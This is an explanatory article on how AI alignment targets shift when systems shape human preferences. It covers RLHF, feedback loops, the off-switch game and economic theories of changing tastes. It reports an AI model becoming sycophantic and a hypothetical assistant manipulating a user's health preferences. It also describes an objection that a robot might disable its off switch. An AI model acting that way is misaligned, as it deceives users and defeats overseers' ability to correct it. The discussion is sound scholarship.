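# Alignment targets when human values are partly shaped by the systems being aligned

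## How an alignment target can depend on the system it is meant to guide

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with what people want or value. It requires an alignment target, which is the standard for judging whether a system's behaviour is aligned. The target may be one person's preferences, a set of values, or norms that a group has agreed on. Most technical work assumes that the target exists before the system does, which becomes a problem when the system changes what people want.

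*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant could count as aligned if it refuses, because Alice foresaw this moment and gave an instruction for it, or if it places the order, because she has a right to change her mind.

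Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training it had learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. The assistant now supports her unhealthy routine, and Alice ends up content with it. The assistant is aligned by the standard of "final Alice", but "initial Alice" would find the outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. In this version the assistant has helped to shape final Alice's wishes, so if those wishes are the target, it meets the target partly by changing it.

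### Preferences, values and where they come from

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another at a particular time. For example, Alice prefers the burger to the salad this evening. A value is a more general and lasting view of what matters, which a person can use to judge their own preferences. Because Alice values her health, she may wish she preferred the salad.

Alignment research often blurs values and preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that philosophers generally use "value" to mean what ought to be promoted in the world, such as justice or well-being, while a common definition in technology design is whatever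 is important to people in their lives. A system that changes what is important to people changes their values in the second sense, but may not change what ought to be promoted.

Economists call preferences exogenous when a model takes them as given from outside, and endogenous when the things the model describes produce or change them. If a friend talks Alice out of her diet, her new preference is exogenous to any model that covers only her and the assistant, but it is endogenous if the assistant talks her out of it.

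### How judgments become a reward

Developers commonly turn people's judgments into a target through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors as labellers, had them write examples of good answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The labellers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model, by trial and error, to produce answers that score highly with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting target is the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers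 and researchers, and not "human values" more broadly.

The assumption that judgments stay put enters with the reward model. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard design comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength and people's choices are noisy signs of it. If answers $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ is

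$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either answer, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula doesn't include who judged or when, so if an annotator favours one answer in March and the other in June, the change looks like noise around a fixed preference. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning was developed around problems with stable rewards, whereas human preferences drift, possibly even while someone labels many examples in a row. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. This is sound advice if annotators have grown tired or careless, but if they have changed their minds, calibration discards the preferences the data were supposed to capture.

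### The feedback loop

When training happens more than once, a shift in people's judgments can feed back into the system that helped to cause it:

1. Developers train a system on people's judgments.
2. People live with the system. They take its advice, read its prose and get used to its manner.
3. Their judgments shift, in part because of what the system has shown or told them.
4. Developers collect the shifted judgments and train the next version on them.

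Parts of this loop are ordinary engineering practice. Ouyang and colleagues remark that developers can repeat the ranking and training steps continuously, gathering new comparisons on the current best model. But the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's outputs were not its customers, so any effect the model had on customers' tastes could not directly influence the rankings. OpenAI later created a more direct route in a 2025 update to GPT‑4o, when it added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It afterwards judged that this and other changes, in combination, may have made the model sycophantic, that is, too ready to please and agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve over time. The episode is good evidence that users' reactions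 reach the training process, but not that anyone's values had changed.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, put the third step into an equation. They observe that earlier work on such loops mostly took preferences to be fixed or exogenous. In their model, $w_t$ stands for how much users like each feature of an output (its tone, say, or its topic) in round $t$, and $\bar{\varphi}_{t+1}$ for the average features of what the retrained model produces. Preferences then move according to

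$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}_{t+1},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which users adapt. Suppose users' liking for a formal tone stands at 0.2, the model's output averages 0.6 on the same scale, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After one round their liking is 0.24, and the next batch of training data will reflect 0.24. Setting $\beta$ to zero brings back the fixed preferences of the earlier work. The equation is an assumption about people and not a measurement of them, so everything depends on how large $\beta$ is in life and on which preferences it applies to.

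The feedback loop can also make evidence seem more independent than it is. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers wrongly treat preference data as unaffected by the model, while users treat the model as an objective third party even though it has learned from people like them. Each side then mistakes its own influence for independent support. Collecting newer data does not fix this, because people whose preferences the system has already changed may sincerely report the changed ones.

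### Facts, means and ends

Not every shift in judgment is a change in what someone cares about. Alice's fast-food order could have at least three quite different histories.

She may have learned from new blood tests that the condition behind the diet has cleared up. She cares about her health as much as ever, but an occasional burger no longer threatens it. Or she may have chosen a new way to reach the same goal. She still wants to lose weight, but has decided to run every morning instead of avoiding certain foods. Or she may have a new goal. She now cares more about easy evenings with friends than about guarding her health, and would order the burger even if the blood tests were bad.

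The order is the same each time, and a click or a ranking records only the order. The formal work does not always distinguish these cases either. Carroll and colleagues use a single symbol for a person's whole "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. That keeps the mathematics general, but teaching Alice some nutrition and wearing down her concern for her health can then appear as the same kind of event. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences more finely, into immediate wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They cite psychological research in which people often keep a goal while changing the actions that serve it.

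Much of the moral disagreement depends on this distinction. Few people object to an assistant that changes Alice's order by telling her something true. If the assistant falsely reassures her that fast food is harmless, her ends stay the same and the familiar objection to deception applies. The hard case is an assistant that says nothing false but still leaves her caring less about her health, because any objection to it has to rest on something other than accuracy.

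The line between means and ends is not always sharp. Kanwal and Tran recall the philosopher John Dewey's view that people form goals while acting, as provisional "ends-in-view", rather than settling them beforehand. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may be running for its own sake a year later, without any single day when the means became an end.

### Preferences made in the asking

A long line of psychological research casts doubt on the assumption made so far, that people already have preferences which a system might then disturb. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviews evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, with whom Slovic sides, says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

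The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 of losing 24, while the long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Participants chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put the higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, whereas choosing draws attention to the odds. If two equally proper ways of asking yield opposite rankings, it is hard to say which ranking people held before they were asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a volume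 of research, *The Construction of Preference*, that takes this problem as its central theme.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen flaws and artefacts that might explain preference reversals, designed experiments around them, and still found the reversals. Others eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered through practice what they really preferred, or the market may have instilled a consistent preference in them. Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs or surgery, so it need not apply to whether someone likes coffee.

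Judging AI output is often unfamiliar work of this kind. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap in 91% of these trials, and some justifications drew entirely on the rejected text. Poor memory may explain part of this, since the page did not show the two answers side by side. Also, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Even so, one would not expect this result from people reporting firm convictions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They still say that many judgments of plain quality are probably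 stable, and that a genuine preference tends to last over time, survive rewording and predict what a person does.

When a preference is constructed, measuring it also influences it. A system influences a person's preferences if they develop differently than they would have under a stated baseline, either without the system's action or under some reference policy. Compared with a baseline in which nobody asked, the wording of a question and the form of the reply can affect which ranking the person forms. The effect can also outlast the question. After people choose between two options, they tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. This pattern could be a statistical artefact, but in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to exclude that artefact and concluded that choosing does change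 preferences. A developer who asks a user to pick the better of two answers therefore partly creates the preference being collected.

Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that a doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple rules for doing this.

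### The question and the main answers

When a system helps shape the preferences it is meant to serve, its alignment target can be defined in several ways. The simplest treats people's preferences as fixed and asks the system to satisfy them. Another accepts that a person's successive selves may disagree and looks for a way to weigh them. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model of sequential choice in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function. A more cautious approach limits how far a system may shift people's preferences from what they would otherwise have become. Others would align systems to idealised values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Still others judge a change in values by how it came about rather than by its content, so the same change might be acceptable if it resulted from good reasons but not from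 manipulation. The philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, and the postphenomenologists who study technology in use, question the assumptions behind most of these answers, because they hold that humans and technologies form each other and that neither is complete before the relation between them.

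## The case for treating preferences as fixed

People who treat preferences as fixed can accept that behaviour changes. They can hold that most apparent changes of taste are changes in something else, such as knowledge, skill or habit, and that anyone explaining the behaviour should look for these before concluding that the person now wants different things.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

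The classic defence is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977). The title is an old saying that there is no disputing about tastes, usually taken to mean that tastes differ and argument cannot change them. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that people don't argue over tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay as they are and are the same for everyone.

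Stigler and Becker distinguish the goods people buy from the "commodities" they ultimately want, such as music appreciation, which households produce by combining goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to a build-up of "consumption capital", which makes each hour of listening produce more appreciation, rather than to a change in taste. If a practised listener gets in half an hour the appreciation that takes a novice an hour, the practised listener will choose more of it. With heroin, past use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces, so a user who is determined to keep up the euphoria takes more heroin but gets less euphoria.

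Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way, against John Kenneth Galbraith's view that it creates desires. Suppose people buy jewellery for the sake of prestige, and that $g$ is the amount of prestige they believe one unit of jewellery brings. If the jewellery costs $p$, the price of a unit of prestige is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{g}.$$

An advertisement that raises $g$ from 1 to 1.25 cuts the price of prestige from 10 to 8, so people buy more even though their tastes haven't changed. The formula works just as well even if the belief is false. This is a problem for applying the idea to AI, because an assistant that misleads Alice about fast food would also count as having only lowered a price.

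Treating preferences as fixed is attractive because it limits the explanations an economist can give. If economists could say that tastes shifted whenever behaviour did, no behaviour would count against their theory. Stigler and Becker complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" that this allows. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained, since people generally buy less of something when its price rises. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly. An economist can always defend stable tastes by adding another hidden stock to the utility function, so the thesis has to be justified through particular models that could turn out wrong.

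### Rational addiction

The best-known of these models is by Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. At each moment a person's utility is $u(y, c, S)$, where $c$ is consumption of the addictive good, $y$ is consumption of everything else, and $S$ is a stock built by past consumption of $c$. Leaving out deliberate spending to run the stock down, it changes according to

$$\dot{S} = c - \delta S,$$

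where $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. The person chooses a whole path of consumption to maximise

$$\int_0^T e^{-\sigma t}\, u\big(y(t), c(t), S(t)\big)\, dt,$$

where $T$ is the length of life and $\sigma$ measures how heavily the person discounts the future.

Suppose that $c$ is the number of fast-food meals Alice eats in a week, and that each costs one unit of other goods. With invented numbers, let her utility be

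$$u = y + 4c - 1.2S - 0.5c^2 - 0.1S^2 + 0.4cS.$$

The negative terms in $S$ represent the harm past meals do to her health. The last term makes another meal more attractive the more she is used to them. If $\delta$ is 0.5 a year, $\sigma$ and the interest rate are both 0.1, and her life is long enough to treat as endless, her best plan is $c = 2 + 0.3S$.

| | At the start | After five years | In the long run |
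|---|---|---|---|
| Stock from past meals | 0 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Meals a week | 2 | 3.9 | 5 |
| Full cost of one more meal | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Utility compared with never eating fast food | 4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Alice more than doubles her fast food and gets less out of it, yet the utility function is the same in every column. She also foresees all this, and weighs both a meal's price of 1 and the future harm it does, which is already worth 1 at the start. If she ignored the future, she would begin at three meals a week and climb towards fifteen. The example also fits Becker and Murphy's reply to critics who said that their addicts were implausibly happy. They answer that addicts may well be unhappy, but would be unhappier still if someone stopped them. If Alice gave up fast food at a stock of 10, her utility would at first fall to 22 below that of someone who had never eaten it.

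Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads to consuming more later. With a quadratic utility function like Alice's, this happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cs} > -\alpha_{ss}.$$

Here $\alpha_{cs}$ is how much the stock adds to the appeal of another meal (0.4 for Alice), and $-\alpha_{ss}$ is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows (0.2). The left side is 0.44, so the condition holds.

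The model predicts that people will cut down on an addictive good as soon as they learn that its price will rise, a prediction that can be tested. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* calls earlier evidence for this very fragile, but reports a better test, using monthly data on cigarettes and tax increases that US states had enacted but not yet brought into force. Consumption dropped when the increases were announced. Becker and Murphy point to the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, citing an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had been cut by 34% eleven years later. Both findings count against the idea that smokers ignore the future. They are weaker evidence for fixed preferences, because someone who expected her own tastes to change could also plan ahead.

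Alice's original instruction to refuse her future requests is harder to explain with Becker and Murphy's model. They contrast their account with those of Jon Elster, Thomas Schelling and others, in which rival personalities struggle for control and one may join Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other. In Becker and Murphy's model, present and future behaviour belong to a single consistent plan. A person with such a plan has no reason to restrict her future choices, but Alice evidently thought she had a reason.

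### Assistance games

The most developed version of the fixed-preference view in AI is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. The value of $\theta$ is drawn at random before the first move, and neither the human nor the robot can change it. The human knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

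Because the human and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn. In one example, they make office supplies, and $\theta$ is the weight she puts on paperclips, with $1-\theta$ on staples. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she acted as though she were alone, she would make two staples, and the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that expects to be taught will make 50 of each, worth 50. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the true goal and the robot has to infer it.

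The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose Alice's assistant wants to book her a cookery course, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant asks, and Alice agrees only when the course is good for her, the average is 6. Asking is worth 4 more than booking immediately because her answer gives the assistant information it lacks. Asking would gain nothing if the assistant were already certain of the course's value to her.

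All this depends on Alice choosing well. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth only 2, and if she errs more often, the assistant does better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot can also become less deferential as it learns. Rohin Shah, in a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a robot with nothing left to learn will pursue its best estimate of the reward and may disable its off switch. Shah thinks this is dangerous only if the estimate is wrong. But if preferences change, an estimate that was right when the robot made it can become wrong.

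Fixing $\theta$ also removes a motive for manipulation. In an assistance game, soothing Alice until she asks for burgers would not change what counts as success, and would make her requests a worse guide to it. But this protection lasts only as long as the reward is fixed. The assistant that learned to soothe Alice was rewarded by its developers for her later satisfaction, which it could change.

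Russell treats the fixed reward as a first model to build on and does not claim that human preferences are in fact fixed. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about them, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information. It also lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the important unsolved problems. This problem is partly philosophical (how to decide for someone whose preferences change) and partly practical (how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to make people easier to satisfy). According to Shah, *Human Compatible* also raises the question of whether a machine should serve present preferences that it can predict will change. A possible answer is for the machine to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences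 about which preferences to have or how they may change. Russell also co-wrote the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which calls the assumption of static preferences unrealistic.

### Respect, paternalism and measurement

The view also has moral support. When people ask Russell whose values he intends to put into machines, he replies that putting in values is the mistake he wants to avoid, and that machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer (quoted by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*). This respects people as they are. If an assistant overrides Alice because a wiser Alice would want something else, someone other than Alice has decided what the wiser Alice wants. The rational addiction model supports a similar distrust of paternalism, since it implies that governments should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to others.

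A fixed target is also easier to measure against. If developers record what Alice wants in January, they can check in June whether the assistant has delivered it. If the standard changes whenever her preferences do, an assistant that talked her out of her diet may score as well as one that helped her keep to it.

These reasons do not all favour the same target. If Alice changes her mind between January and June, the January record is still a stable yardstick, but following it no longer respects what she wants now. Russell's phrase about which *life* a person would prefer suggests a solution, because a ranking of whole lives could already cover what should happen when tastes change. But if people construct preferences even between two casino bets, as Slovic's evidence suggests, few are likely to have a settled ranking of entire lives for a machine to discover. Carroll and colleagues doubt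 that each person has a single "true reward function", and think that it would be out of reach in practice even if it existed.

### Putting the person inside the state

Becker and Murphy's model suggests a more technical way to treat preferences as fixed. Their utility function never changes because it takes the changing part of the person, $S$, as an input. An AI designer could do the same with a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. If $\theta_t$ now stands for the person's changing cognitive state, the designer can define an enlarged state $\dot{s}_t = (s_t, \theta_t)$ and a single reward function $R(\dot{s}_t, a_t, \dot{s}_{t+1})$. The problem is then well defined again, and the designer can use standard methods to search for the policy with the highest expected reward.

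The designer still has to decide what numbers to put into $R$. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energised, and energised Diana rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Over three steps, starting tired, the totals depend on whose ratings the designer uses:

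| Whose ratings count | Nudge every time | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's, throughout | −300 | 30 |
| Energised Diana's, throughout | 300 | −300 |
| Those of Diana as she is at each step | 100 | 30 |

The enlarged state is the same in all three rows. Many designers would choose the last row by default because it takes the rating from the current state. Carroll and colleagues point out that this choice is contestable too, because it ignores how Diana will see the same step a moment later and can reward a system for changing her. They also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward can represent any chosen way of scoring whole histories. The existence of a fixed reward function is therefore no reason to prefer one way of scoring over another.

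In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer decides how much to consume knowing what it will do to her, so her plan shows how she weighs her later states against her present one. The AI designer lacks this answer because Diana has made no such plan, and the trainer, rather than Diana, changes her state.

Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but would want it to if it had already turned him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues give him exactly the same ratings as Diana. Someone might reasonably side with Diana after she is energised and with Bob before he becomes a believer, but no rule that uses only the ratings and how they change can do both. A designer could add facts that distinguish the two cases, such as whether the system misled the person, but would then have to decide which of those facts give one of the person's evaluations authority over another.

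## How economics and decision theory judge welfare when tastes change

Economists face a version of Diana's problem whenever a policy changes the tastes people will use to judge it. Suppose a city closes its centre to cars. Most residents oppose the plan at first, but after two years they like the quiet streets and would vote against reopening them. The policy made them worse off by their old preferences but better off by their new ones. If the city had dropped the plan, they would still prefer to drive, so they would end up approving of whichever decision the city made.

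Changing tastes are awkward for welfare economics, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's own preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares judging a policy by preferences that the policy itself changes to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks economists, including Stigler and Becker, have kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to keep judging welfare by what individuals themselves want. His alternative starts from the idea that such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

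The problem is wider still if whole economic systems shape tastes, as Samuel Bowles argues in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players tend to offer less when experimenters present the game as a sale. Bowles also cites the sociologist Melvin Kohn's research, which found that people who direct their own work come to value self-direction more, including in their children. Kohn's research is better evidence of changed values, because players who offer less in a sale may only think that a sale calls for different behavior. If Bowles is right, economists cannot settle whether markets are better than some alternative just by asking which satisfies preferences more fully, because each would produce people with somewhat different preferences.

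### Improvement one step at a time

Sometimes a person prefers whichever of two situations she is used to. In such cases, von Weizsäcker asks whether she could get from one to the other by a series of steps, each of which she would welcome when she reached it. If such steps could take her from the first situation to the second but not back, the second is in one sense better.

Alice's meals can show how this works, with invented numbers adapted from von Weizsäcker's own example of two goods. Let $f$ and $h$ be the fast-food and home-cooked meals she eats in a week, and let $w$ be the ratio of fast food to home cooking that she is used to. Her satisfaction is

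$$u = -\left(\frac{w}{f} + \frac{1}{h}\right).$$

More of either kind of meal brings $u$ closer to zero and so makes her better off. The more fast food she is used to, the more it matters to her. If she is used to $(f, h)$, a little algebra shows that she will welcome a change to $(f', h')$ when

$$\frac{f}{f'} + \frac{h}{h'} < 2.$$

| Used to (fast food, home-cooked) | Offered | Left side of the test | Does she welcome it? |
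|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 12 | 8, 6 | 2.25 | No |
| 2, 12 | 5, 8 | 1.90 | Yes |
| 5, 8 | 8, 6 | 1.96 | Yes |
| 8, 6 | 2, 12 | 4.50 | No |

Alice would refuse to go straight from 2 and 12 to 8 and 6, but she would get there willingly by way of 5 and 8, and would then refuse to go straight back. Von Weizsäcker calls such a chain an improving sequence. Each situation is better than the one before, judged by the tastes the earlier situation gave the person.

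In this example, no sequence of improvements can lead back to its starting point. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so every change that passes the test must raise $f \times h$. Along Alice's route the product rises from 24 to 40 to 48, and it would have to fall for her to return to her original diet. She can also reach any diet with a higher product by taking small enough steps. The product therefore ranks all her possible diets independently of which one she is used to.

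Von Weizsäcker's theorems extend this result to a whole class of changing tastes. Write $y \succ_x x$ to mean that someone used to $x$ prefers $y$ to it. He calls preferences adaptive if, for every pair of situations,

$$y \succ_x x \quad \text{implies} \quad y \succ_y x,$$

and if the same holds when "prefers" becomes "likes at least as much". For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case, since a preference that never changes obviously survives the move. Under further conditions, adaptive preferences guarantee that improving sequences never circle. There is then a function $V$, which von Weizsäcker calls a quasi-utility function, such that $V(y) > V(x)$ exactly when an improving sequence leads from $x$ to $y$. In the example, $V$ is the product of the two kinds of meal.

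The reasoning is easiest to follow if satisfaction is comparable across tastes and a person is never less satisfied with a situation after getting used to it. Writing $U(x_1; x_0)$ for the satisfaction that $x_1$ gives someone used to $x_0$,

$$U(x_0; x_0) < U(x_1; x_0) \le U(x_1; x_1) < U(x_2; x_1) \le U(x_2; x_2) < \dots$$

Each step raises satisfaction, and getting used to the result never lowers it, so a chain of these steps cannot end where it began. The full theorems do not require satisfaction to be comparable in this way, but they do need other assumptions.

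### When the steps run in a circle

In the abstract of his 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker writes that welfare economics remains possible "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The summary of von Weizsäcker (2014), *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, also uses "if and only if", this time for the absence of circles. But the 2013 paper itself contains an example of adaptive preferences that do go in a circle. It has three unnamed options, which could be ways for Alice to spend her evenings:

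| What she is used to | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Running | Cooking | Painting |
| Running | Painting | Running | Cooking |
| Painting | Cooking | Painting | Running |

Each row is a consistent ranking, and whenever she prefers a new activity to her old one, she still prefers it once she is used to it. Yet she would willingly switch from cooking to running, from running to painting, and from painting back to cooking.

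To rule this out, von Weizsäcker assumes that preferences are continuous, so that small changes in a bundle of goods do not suddenly reverse them, and that people always want more of everything. With two goods, he also assumes that if a person's tastes change, her old and new indifference curves (lines joining bundles she likes equally) through any bundle either coincide or cross only at that bundle. With more than two goods, he adds the assumption that whenever someone can improve from $x$ to $z$ by way of $y$, she could also do so by way of some mixture of $x$ and $z$. This mixing assumption is plausible for quantities of food but less so for careers or religions, which people cannot always mix.

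The theorem also differs between his papers. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, defines adaptive preferences as those whose improving paths never lead back to where they started, and proves that the ordering $V$ exists. The paper therefore assumes the property that the 2013 paper sets out to derive from people's attachment to what they are used to. The 2013 derivation fully covers only a simplified model, in which tastes adjust fully to each change before the next one comes. For tastes that adjust gradually, von Weizsäcker also assumes that a person getting used to an unchanging situation never becomes less satisfied with it along the way.

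The theorem fails in a more basic way when tastes favor novelty. Suppose Alice prefers the sea when she lives in the mountains, and the mountains when she lives by the sea. Moving back and forth is then an endless improving sequence, and a removal firm could charge her for every move. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and accepts that someone could lead a person who has them through such a sequence without any real improvement.

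But he denies that an ordinary taste for variety is a counterexample. Someone who wants fish after several days of meat can have stable preferences about a week's meals, so economists should look at periods long enough to contain the whole cycle. This works well for meals, but if a person tires of each city or career after ten years, such a period would take up much of a life and leave few choices to judge.

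The ordering also assumes that people's long-run choices depend on what they can afford and not on where they start. Von Weizsäcker suspects that this assumption often fails. He observes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system of paying for health care. One system may rank above the others, but there may be no series of small, affordable steps that leads to it, and people used to a worse system will not want to leave it.

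### What the ordering can justify

Even if $V$ exists, we need a further argument that it measures welfare. Von Weizsäcker supplies one with his Improvement Axiom, which holds that people prefer an improving sequence to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. He presents the axiom as a modest claim about how people feel about progress. He contrasts it with the meta-preferences that Gary Becker and Amartya Sen use, which in his view bring fixed preferences back at a higher level.

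Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds the axiom plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Each of Alice's steps towards 8 fast-food meals a week, for example, was an improvement by her tastes at the time, but she might well have declined the first step if she had seen the whole route. Vanberg also finds a gap in the argument, since preferring a whole sequence to staying in the initial situation does not imply that the last situation is better than the first.

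His larger worry is coercion. If $V$ shows what is truly better for Alice, she is mistaken to refuse the jump from 2 and 12 to 8 and 6, and a government could impose it for her own good. Vanberg contrasts this with "choice individualism", a position taken from Viktor Vanberg, which holds that people should be allowed to choose regardless of what would serve them best. That view doesn't require a single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

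Philosophers have mostly used "adaptive preferences" for preferences they find suspect. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, the fox has lost nothing, because it no longer wants the grapes. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them because it could not reach them, so its indifference is not evidence that going without them is harmless. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning by experience. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will probably still prefer it when a city flat becomes available, whereas a preference like the fox's tends to reverse once the option is available.

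Von Weizsäcker acknowledges that he uses "adaptive preferences" in a sense close to Elster's, and his ordering $V$ partly addresses Elster's concern. If the fox would acquire a taste for grapes when offered a few at a time, $V$ can rank a life with grapes above a life without them even while the fox says it isn't interested. But the theorem assumes that more of any good is never unwelcome, so it can describe a fox that has lost interest in grapes but not one that would refuse free ones. $V$ also does not depend on whether the fox gave up grapes out of frustration or because it liked mice better, which is the distinction that matters most to Elster.

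### Weighing present and future selves

Another approach gives weight to both a person's present and future selves when they disagree. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, use this approach to explain how people might choose their own preferences. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person's "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight she gives to the worldview she expects to have, compared with the one she has now.

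In a problem that Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) solve in the online appendix, worldviews lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with worldview $\alpha$ chooses a new one, $\alpha'$, to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha', z(\alpha')) + \lambda\,U(\alpha, z(\alpha')).$$

Here $z(\alpha')$ is the action she will take once she holds the new worldview. The first term is how good that action will seem to her then, the second is how good it seems to her now, and $\lambda$ is the weight on her present view. At $\lambda = 1$ she judges the future entirely by her present worldview, and at $\lambda = 0$ she adopts whichever worldview will leave her most pleased with what she then does. With only two possible actions, as in this problem, she always ends up at one end of the scale, except at a single threshold, where she is indifferent between the two ends. The theory is meant to explain behaviour,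 so it does not prescribe a value of $\lambda$.

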